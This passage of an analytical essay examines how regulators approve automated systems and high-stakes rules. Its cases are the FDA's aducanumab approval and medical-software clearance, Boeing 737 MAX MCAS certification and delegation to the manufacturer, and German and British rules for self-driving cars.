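The officials did record their reasons, pointing to the lack of good treatments and to a relationship, in the successful trial, between plaque removal and slower decline. Later evidence gives their reasoning some support. A confirmatory trial found a clinical benefit from lecanemab, which also removes plaque, and the FDA gave donanemab, another such drug, traditional approval in 2024. Plaque removal therefore looks like a better predictor of clinical benefit than many critics thought in 2021, but that doesn't show that aducanumab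 worked. Biogen stopped selling aducanumab in 2024 and ended the trial meant to determine whether it worked.

The FDA's internal review found the early contacts with Biogen appropriate but the joint document inappropriate, given the disagreement among staff. HHS OIG then examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and a drug to prevent premature birth. OIG chose ten of the 24 after people had complained about them, so its findings do not show what share of all accelerated approvals is flawed. It recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its new internal council on accelerated approval, but the FDA disagreed.

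### Fees and the revolving door

Since 1992 sponsors have paid the FDA to review their applications, and the fee for a new drug with clinical data is now more than $4 million. In return, the agency commits to target dates for its decisions. Industry fees cover most of the cost of drug review, and every five years the FDA negotiates the terms with industry before Congress renews them. This gives companies influence over how the agency works, though the application fee is the same whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug. The fees also fund reviewers, and faster reviews help patients when a drug works.

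The deadlines may be more of a problem than the money. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the data.

Reviewers also move to the companies they regulated. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer drugs for the agency. Of the 26 who had left, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who headed the drug centre when it approved aducanumab, became Pfizer's chief medical officer in 2025, soon after leaving the FDA. A reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend the industry. But companies also hire former reviewers for their skill at finding weaknesses in an application, which reviewers develop by being strict.

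None of this proves that industry has captured the FDA, since a captured agency would be unlikely to hold back so many drugs that its committees had endorsed. Even the aducanumab case is ambiguous. The House inquiry found that FDA staff recommended a label covering everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested the drug only on patients in the early stages. It also found that Biogen accepted the label despite misgivings among its own team. The two organizations seem to have worked together so closely that neither was checking the other.

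### Committees in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees where the law allowed. GAO describes these members as non-voting, so removing them affects the committees' discussions more than their votes. The agency has also convened "expert panels", which its officials say are not subject to the federal law on advisory committees.

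Several FDA panel votes in the summer of 2026 went against the agency's earlier decisions or its scientists. In June a panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another panel supported a melanoma drug that the agency had rejected twice and that its scientists still had concerns about (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

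The same month, a panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) notes that there was little substantive evidence of their benefits or safety. In June, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) had reported that some of the panel's experts promoted these products. FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. A committee can correct an agency that is too strict, but officials can also appoint members who will endorse what those officials already want.

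The FDA staff who might resist are short-handed. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from a mass departure in 2025. The commissioner, who settles disputes among staff, is a temporary appointee. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported Brenner's return on 1 December.

### How strict the standard should be

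The FEE opinion piece *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that officials are too cautious because deaths from delay go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) offer a way to calculate how much caution is right. They assign a harm to each kind of error and look for the standard that minimizes total expected harm.

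As a simplified example, suppose the FDA approves any drug whose trial score is above a threshold. Useless drugs score 0 on average and effective ones 2.8, and chance makes scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. With the conventional threshold of 1.96, the FDA would approve 2.5 per cent of useless drugs and reject 20 per cent of effective ones.

Let A be the harm of approving a useless drug and R the harm of rejecting an effective one. If half of all candidate drugs work, the best threshold is 1.4 + ln(A/R)/2.8, where ln is the natural logarithm. A deadlier disease makes R larger, which lowers the threshold.

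| A compared with R | Best threshold | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times as large | 2.47 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 5 times as large | 1.97 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Equal | 1.40 | 8% | 8% |
| One-fifth as large | 0.83 | 20% | 2.4% |

In this example, the conventional standard is right only if approving a useless drug does almost five times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. Suppose instead that, for a disease in the bottom row, approving a useless drug does 1 unit of harm and rejecting an effective one does 5. Across 100 useless and 100 effective drugs, the conventional standard causes 2.5 + (20 × 5) = 102.5 units of harm, and the looser one causes about 20 + (2.4 × 5) = 32.

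The full model also chooses the size of the trial and uses data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harms. In the 2015 version, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best standard for pancreatic cancer would approve 27.9 per cent of useless drugs, about eleven times the usual 2.5 per cent, and that the usual standard was too lenient for prostate cancer.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. A looser standard would tempt companies to submit weaker drugs. If only one candidate in five worked, the best false-approval rate in the bottom row would fall from 20 per cent to about 9. Useless drugs also cost money and can draw patients away from better treatment or from trials. But a uniform 2.5 per cent rate also rests on unstated assumptions about harm. The FDA does relax its demands for deadly diseases, mainly through accelerated approval and the judgement of its officials,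 but it does not publish how much of one harm it will accept to reduce another. Its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier information, could make such judgements more explicit. However, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes with some disappointment that the first approach in the guidance is to calibrate these trials to the usual false-positive rate.

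### Which medical software needs clearance

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. The law firm guide Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains the FDA's latest reading of the test. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
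- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline and shows its reasoning can be exempt from FDA review. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse images, such as one that reads brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the front of the radiologist's queue.

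In January 2026, the FDA eased its enforcement policy for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA issues key guidance updates for digital health and wellness* reports that the change also covers certain prediction software. Use in time-critical decisions can still bring a product under review, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Critics had complained that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress had not written. They included the chair of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency may therefore have moved closer to the statute, but it did so without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call unusual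 for changes of this size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

Software that avoids review can perform poorly without anyone outside the hospital noticing. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis warning model that the FDA had not cleared, made by the records company Epic. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays.

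The evidence the FDA requires for software that needs its permission depends on the software's risk and novelty. Most AI devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of product with low or moderate risk can use the "De Novo" route, and high-risk devices need full approval. In 2018, the FDA authorized the first AI program for stroke triage, made by Viz.ai. The evidence included a comparison of the program with two neuroradiologists on 300 stored scans, but the agency did not require a trial showing that patients recovered better.

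### Approving updates in advance

A learned rule can change whenever its maker retrains the model, and a new application for every version would be slow. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again, but other changes may need a new application.

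Suppose the maker of a stroke program wants to retrain it on scans from new machines. Its plan could require every version, before release, to detect at least 90 per cent of strokes in a test set that the developers have never used for training, both overall and among women, men and each age group.

If the plan lets each version perform up to one percentage point worse than the last, five updates can lower detection from 92 to 87 per cent without breaking any rule. A fixed minimum detection rate prevents this. The manufacturer also runs the tests itself, so the FDA delegates some of the approval, though less than is delegated in aviation. The FDA can inspect the records, but it may learn of a bad update only after hospitals have used it.

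### The value judgement in a threshold

A triage program scores each scan and moves those above a threshold to the front of the queue. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a stroke. With a low threshold, the program catches 95 strokes and raises 180 false alarms, while with a high one it catches 85 and raises 45. The lower threshold catches ten more strokes but raises 135 more false alarms, each of which delays other patients, including some with urgent conditions.

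The FDA reviews this choice indirectly. It asks for the share of strokes the program catches and the share of healthy scans it correctly leaves unflagged. Under its guidance on new devices, reviewers should consider the harm from both kinds of error. But either threshold in the example would meet a requirement that both shares reach 80 per cent, since the program catches 95 per cent of strokes and leaves 80 per cent of healthy scans unflagged at the low threshold, and 85 and 95 per cent at the high one. The agency does not normally ask an advisory committee, let alone the public, how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed stroke.

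In practice the manufacturer proposes how its software should perform, and the FDA decides whether that performance is acceptable. Under the 510(k) route, the next manufacturer can use that performance as its benchmark. One decision about acceptable harm can therefore apply to later products without anyone defending it again, as with the drugs that followed eteplirsen.

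## Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software

Aircraft manufacturers, like the makers of medical software, can build on an earlier approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967. On 8 March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as the twelfth variant of that design. The new model had software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor had activated the software.

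The software exposed everyone on board to the same danger, unlike a transplant score, which chooses between people. The case is therefore evidence about whether prior approval reliably catches a dangerous rule, but not about whether a rule is fair.

### A function that relied on one sensor

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up even more when it was already high. To counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the pilots brought the nose back up with their electric switches, MCAS stopped, but it started again after five seconds if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

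On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. On the Lion Air flight, the two readings differed by about 21 degrees. Software that compared the sensors could have detected either fault.

### How Boeing rated the danger

A manufacturer rates how bad each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. A "major" failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault, however rare, may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in rarer conditions, such as a very tight turn. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor.

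The rating depended on how fast pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains why. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. By then the stabilizer would have moved 1.08 degrees, which they could easily correct.

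The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to notice a fault and three to react, although test pilots know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no study supporting these figures and traced the three seconds to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

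According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. The final version of MCAS could complete its full movement of 2.5 degrees in ten seconds.

For the hazardous rating, Boeing also put the chance of being in the rarer flight conditions at one in 1,000 and multiplied this by the chance of a system failure. The system then needed a failure rate of only one in 10,000 to reach one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that engineers should use the one-in-1,000 figure to choose test flights, not to show that a failure is rare enough.

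Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each of them. But if each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the crew undo only 1.5, the stabilizer is 3 degrees out of position after three activations. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

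Boeing had some basis for relying on pilots. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting electric power to the stabilizer, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power but then could not move the stabilizer by hand at high speed.

### The analysis stopped at Revision C

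Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traces this change through the versions of the software requirements. Boeing analysed Revision C, which covered only high speeds, and added the low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

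Boeing saw no need to update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. A given stabilizer movement does have less effect at low speed, but Boeing's reasoning is a poor basis for predicting what happens when the software activates repeatedly while the aircraft is gaining speed.

The approval rules made the gap easier to miss. For a variation on an existing aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the changed parts, and any parts those changes affect, meet the rules. The angle sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and although they affected MCAS, MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not cover that effect.

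Boeing's analysis of sensor failures covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already counted this as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But with MCAS, one failure was enough to endanger the aircraft. If each sensor failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The danger would therefore be 100,000 times more frequent with MCAS, even though the worst case was the same.

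A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed also differed from its approved description. On most MAX aircraft, it did not work unless the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

A change plan like those the Food and Drug Administration now approves for medical software could have set the 0.6-degree limit in advance and required a new application to exceed it.

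### Who learned of the change

The transportation department's inspector general compiled a timeline of the approval, published by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020). As Insurance Journal (2020) reported, Boeing showed the FAA 482 slides at a meeting in May 2012, and only two lines of text mentioned MCAS. Boeing described it as a minor modification. The FAA's offices later had different information about the 2016 change:

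| FAA staff | Their task | Did they know? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | Flying the aircraft | Knew that MCAS worked over a wider range |
| Certification engineers | Checking the design against the safety rules | No |
| Staff responsible for pilot training | Deciding what pilots had to learn | No |

Shortly after the change, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

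The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that the FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and more later. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too. Boeing employees therefore checked, on the public's behalf, an analysis of software that Boeing had since changed.

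### Expertise, pressure and an outdated description

The FAA was certainly short of expertise. Its Boeing office had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, to oversee five families of aircraft and a delegated organization of about 1,500 people. The agency had very few specialists in how people use machines, and nobody singled out MCAS for their attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But extra engineers would have helped only if they had seen the current version of MCAS, and what the flight-test staff knew about it never reached the agency's existing engineers.

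The evidence about pressure is mixed. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff during the MAX programme. These employees had to try to resolve problems internally before taking them to the FAA, and had to give Boeing a summary of any technical conversation with the agency. According to Insurance Journal, however, none of the problems with delegation that the inspector general identified at the time related directly to the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing staff had questioned both the single sensor and the repeated activations before certification, without those concerns reaching the FAA. This shows a lack of independence more clearly than it shows that anyone threatened them. (Private assessors of AI systems could face the same conflict.)

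The outdated description explains the most because it helps explain the other two failures. FAA managers with few engineers had little reason to assign them to a function that looked minor, and delegated staff could check the paperwork without examining the final design. Still, an accurate description might not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's engineers finally reviewed MCAS in detail. In December 2018 the agency estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA had told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software due on 12 April 2019. The Ethiopian flight crashed a month before that date. By then the FAA knew how MCAS worked, but it was still relying on pilots to react correctly.

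In a report written by Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames "regulatory capture". Republican leaders on the committee, quoted by AJOT, had earlier been milder, concluding from the inspector general's timeline that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-examine. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This does not rule out capture, because an industry can influence the process itself. But Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate, as Elias (2021) notes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A law signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash directed the agency to make fuller use of delegation. Elected legislators therefore chose at least part of the shift towards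 industry.

### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new aircraft. To replace Boeing's 1,500 delegated staff, the FAA's Boeing office would have had to become more than 30 times larger and recruit many of the new people from the industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review holds that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays engaged.

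Supporters of delegation can also cite aviation's safety record. In the five years before the review, airlines worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It does not show how much delegation contributed or whether closer checking would have prevented more deaths, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also helped make flying safe.

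### What changed after the crashes

The FAA kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues it reviewed. The new software compares both sensors, normally activates only once per event, and cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

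In December 2020 Congress changed the rules for FAA delegation. Under the main restriction, the FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has validated the assumptions about how people will behave (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, 2020). Senator Cantwell's office lists flight controls as an example of such a feature, so the restriction would cover MCAS. Since 2022 the FAA has also had to approve each new employee whom an aircraft manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. The law forbids interference with these employees' work and repeals parts of the 2018 law that promoted delegation.

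These reforms address expertise and pressure more fully than the outdated description. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit and lists two as still open. One of the two is that the FAA update its rule on changed aircraft, which did not require Boeing to reassess the unchanged angle sensors.

### Delegation in 2025 and 2026

The FAA renewed Boeing's general authorization for three years in May 2025. It was slower to return the final check on each new aircraft, which it had taken over from Boeing in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency alternated weeks in issuing the certificates that follow this check (FAA, 2025). FAA (2026) reports that both found comparable production quality over eight months, and Boeing resumed final checks and certification for all aircraft of both types on 20 July 2026.

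Alternating weeks gave the FAA a useful comparison, although Boeing's staff knew the agency was watching. But the comparison tested only whether Boeing could check that each aircraft matched its approved design. Both crashed aircraft could have passed that check with MCAS built exactly as Boeing intended. Production had needed attention for other reasons. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month, and the limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

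The FAA has kept closer control over design. On 3 August 2026 it approved the MAX-7, a smaller model, after almost a decade. According to FAA (2026), the agency had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Two months later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification, citing long approval times and foreign competition, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*. Part of the MAX-7's approval time, which was long for a variation on an existing aircraft, was spent redesigning an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. The FAA had missed this fault when it approved the earlier MAX models.

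## Self-driving vehicles in Germany and Britain

The software of a self-driving car can shift risk from one person to another, whereas the flight software of the 737 MAX endangered everyone on board equally. Germany and Britain both require a public authority to approve a self-driving car before it drives without a human driver. Germany's parliament added a rule for unavoidable crashes to its road traffic law in 2021. The British government is preparing a general standard of good driving, which it plans to put before Parliament in 2027.

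### The German ethics commission

In July 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission to advise on the ethics of programming automated cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. According to Traffic Technology Today, the members included lawyers, engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and theologians. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* adds that industry was represented. Daimler, Volkswagen and Germany's largest motoring club each had an executive on the commission, but no cyclists' or pedestrians' organization had a seat.

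The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules after nine months of work, and the German cabinet adopted a plan to implement them that August. Many of the rules are uncontroversial, such as one listed by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, that requires a record of whether the human or the computer was driving. The commission also held that automated driving is justified only if it causes less harm than human driving, and that introducing it may then be an ethical duty.

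Under the best-known rule, a car that cannot avoid a crash may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It may not, for example, steer towards a pensioner to spare a child. Respondents to the Moral Machine, a worldwide online survey, tended to prefer sparing the young.

### Three people or one

The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count. Suppose a car cannot stop in time and will hit three people if it stays on course or one if it swerves. The rule on unavoidable crashes forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it also states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

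The ban on offsetting is well established in German law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save a larger number of people on the ground. The argument for programming cars to reduce the number of victims is that a programmer, unlike a fighter pilot, acts before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, even the person the car eventually hits had reason to want it. The commission reported that its members did not fully agree on this, and recommended further study.

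The argument depends heavily on the word "equally". Suppose 100 such crashes happen each year, and the three people are straight ahead in half of them. Cars that always stay on course kill (50 × 3) + (50 × 1) = 200 people, while cars that always steer towards the smaller number kill 100. If everyone is equally likely to be in either position, steering towards the smaller number halves everyone's risk.

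But if the lone person is always a cyclist and the three are always pedestrians at a crossing, the second program cuts pedestrian deaths from 150 to zero and doubles cyclist deaths from 50 to 100. Cyclists then have no reason to want it, even before anyone knows which of them will die. Whether the argument works therefore depends partly on who tends to be where on the road, which researchers can measure.

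### Section 1e of the road traffic law

The law of July 2021 allows driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas. Section 1e requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must damage one thing or another, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it must endanger one human life or another, it uses "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

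A self-driving car is allowed to hit a parked van to avoid a pedestrian, but not to choose between two people by age. The German triage law of 2022 also bars doctors from choosing between patients by age.

Section 1e does not settle the case of the three and the one. The number of people in a place is not a personal characteristic of any of them, so a manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce harm lets the car swerve. A lawyer for the one could reply that the constitution forbids offsetting lives. Parliament also left out the part of the commission's rule that barred people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who take no part in them. That part would have protected a pedestrian on the pavement from a car swerving to save its passengers.

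Germany has approved fewer rules for life-and-death decisions by self-driving vehicles than it seems to have. Manufacturers still have to decide how much the number of people at risk should count and how to weigh passengers against bystanders. Parliament has not authorized these choices, and the law does not require manufacturers to publish them.

### How the motor authority checks the rule

The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and authorities in each state approve the area where it may drive. The manufacturer gives the KBA a description of the system, a risk assessment and a binding declaration that the vehicle meets section 1e. The KBA can also have the vehicle tested and require data from vehicles in use.

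A track test can show whether a car stops for a dummy in the road. It is much harder to show that a person's age has no effect on the car's path when it cannot stop. One way to run a subgroup test of the rule itself would be to simulate the same crash thousands of times, replace an adult with a child or an older person, and check whether the car's path changes. The law does not specify such a test, and a simulation built and run by the manufacturer would still be the manufacturer's evidence.

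The KBA's record in the diesel scandal is a reason to worry about this. It had approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. The test results came from technical services that manufacturers chose and paid. American researchers drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment and found far higher emissions than in the laboratory. US regulators made the fraud public in September 2015, and the KBA then ordered a recall of about 2.4 million cars in Germany. In 2023 a court in Schleswig ruled that the KBA's approval of one of Volkswagen's software fixes was unlawful, because the updated software still reduced exhaust cleaning at ordinary outdoor temperatures.

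The KBA may simply have trusted documents it lacked the means to check, so the scandal does not prove regulatory capture, although the unlawful approval of the fix is harder to excuse. Since 2020, European law has also required national authorities to test cars already on sale, but such testing works poorly for a rule about unavoidable crashes. The American researchers could measure emissions on any journey, whereas an unavoidable crash might happen once in billions of kilometres, too rarely to observe in road tests. If a manufacturer's declaration about section 1e were wrong, the KBA might never find out.

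### Rare crashes and everyday risk

Many engineers and philosophers think that unavoidable crashes have received far too much attention. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in 2016 that the field should move from such dilemmas to risk management. In 2018, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argued for studying mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing. A car's software can rarely predict with certainty that the car will hit one of two people, but it constantly makes small choices about speed and distance that slightly change many people's risk.

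A hypothetical fleet shows how much these choices can matter. If one million cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, they cover 15 billion kilometres in total. If a real dilemma occurs once every 5 billion kilometres, the fleet faces three a year. If each car also overtakes 1,000 cyclists a year, the fleet makes one billion such overtakes.

| Choice | How often it arises each year | Collisions |
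|---|---|---|
| Whom to hit in a dilemma | 3 times | 3, whatever the rule |
| Overtaking with a gap of 2 metres | 1 billion times | 10, at 1 in 100 million |
| Overtaking with a gap of 1.5 metres | 1 billion times | 30, at 3 in 100 million |

German traffic law requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere. A car may leave more, but someone has to decide how much extra room justifies a longer wait behind the bicycle. The extra half-metre prevents 20 collisions a year, whereas the dilemma rule only changes who is hit in three collisions.

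One reply is that even three crashes a year need a public rule, because otherwise the manufacturer makes the rule alone. In 2016 a Mercedes manager told a car magazine that the company's cars would save their occupants first, and the company then disowned the remark. Such a choice arguably should not depend on what a manager says in an interview. A larger fleet would also meet more dilemmas, and a country that waits for a crash before deciding how to handle them will decide under pressure.

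A self-driving car's choices in dilemmas may not be separate from its choices in ordinary driving. Some driving software scores each possible path by the chance of hitting someone and the harm that would follow. If the software gives harm to a passenger twice the weight of harm to a cyclist, that weighting affects how much room the car leaves cyclists in ordinary traffic as well as what it does in a dilemma.

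The same overlap complicates the ban on using personal characteristics. German law requires drivers to take extra care near children and older people, and a self-driving car should likewise slow down for a child beside the road. It must therefore respond to age while a collision is still avoidable, but ignore age once a collision is certain. Software may estimate the chance of a collision at 90 per cent, then 97, then 99, with no clear point at which the rule should switch. The critics are right that most of the harm lies in everyday driving. The clearest rule in section 1e covers very little of that harm, and the general duty to avoid and reduce harm does not settle the trade-offs.

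### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain has no special rule for dilemmas. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. Under the Act, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before it can drive itself. To pass, it must be intended by its maker to drive itself and be able to do so safely and legally. The transport secretary decides whether it passes, and must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles.

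Ministers published a draft of that statement on 17 June 2026. Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper, sets out its ten principles:

1. Obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide for road users.
2. Stay in control of the vehicle.
3. Anticipate hazards and respond to them.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
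7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk.
8. Respond safely to the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Suit the territory where the vehicle will operate.

Principle 7 names children, older people and disabled people, so British cars will have to take account of some of the personal characteristics that German cars must ignore in an unavoidable crash.

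The Act requires principles framed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make British roads safer with them than without them. The Law Commissions had also considered two other standards: a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average human driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else.

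A careful and competent driver is better than average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these impaired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of the total distance and cause 50 of every 100 crashes. The others cause the remaining 50 over nine-tenths of the distance, so they would cause about 56 (50 ÷ 0.9) if they drove all of it. A self-driving car that matched the careful drivers would therefore have about 44 per cent fewer crashes than average over the same distance.

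The previous government had proposed the same benchmark, which 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation supported and 39 per cent opposed. Several opponents wanted a more ambitious benchmark, while others doubted that vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions. Because people chose whether to respond, the figures are weak evidence of public opinion.

The Department for Transport rejects a higher standard partly because nobody has defined one that officials could measure. This argument is weak, because the department's own 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. Respondents listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.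 The department argues more convincingly that a higher British standard would add to what international rules require and could delay cars that are already safer than most drivers.

### Six workshops

The Department for Transport also paid for research on what the public thinks of the benchmark. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), by the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility, describes six workshops with a total of 84 people. Leicester represented cities, Stirling represented smaller towns, and the Norfolk village of Acle and its surroundings represented the countryside. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers.

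Participants discussed road safety, questioned an expert, sorted cards describing driving situations, and decided which kinds of evidence would convince them. Between surveys taken before and after these activities, the share who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 38 to 73 per cent, and the share who thought the same standard could apply to humans and machines rose from 55 to 89 per cent.

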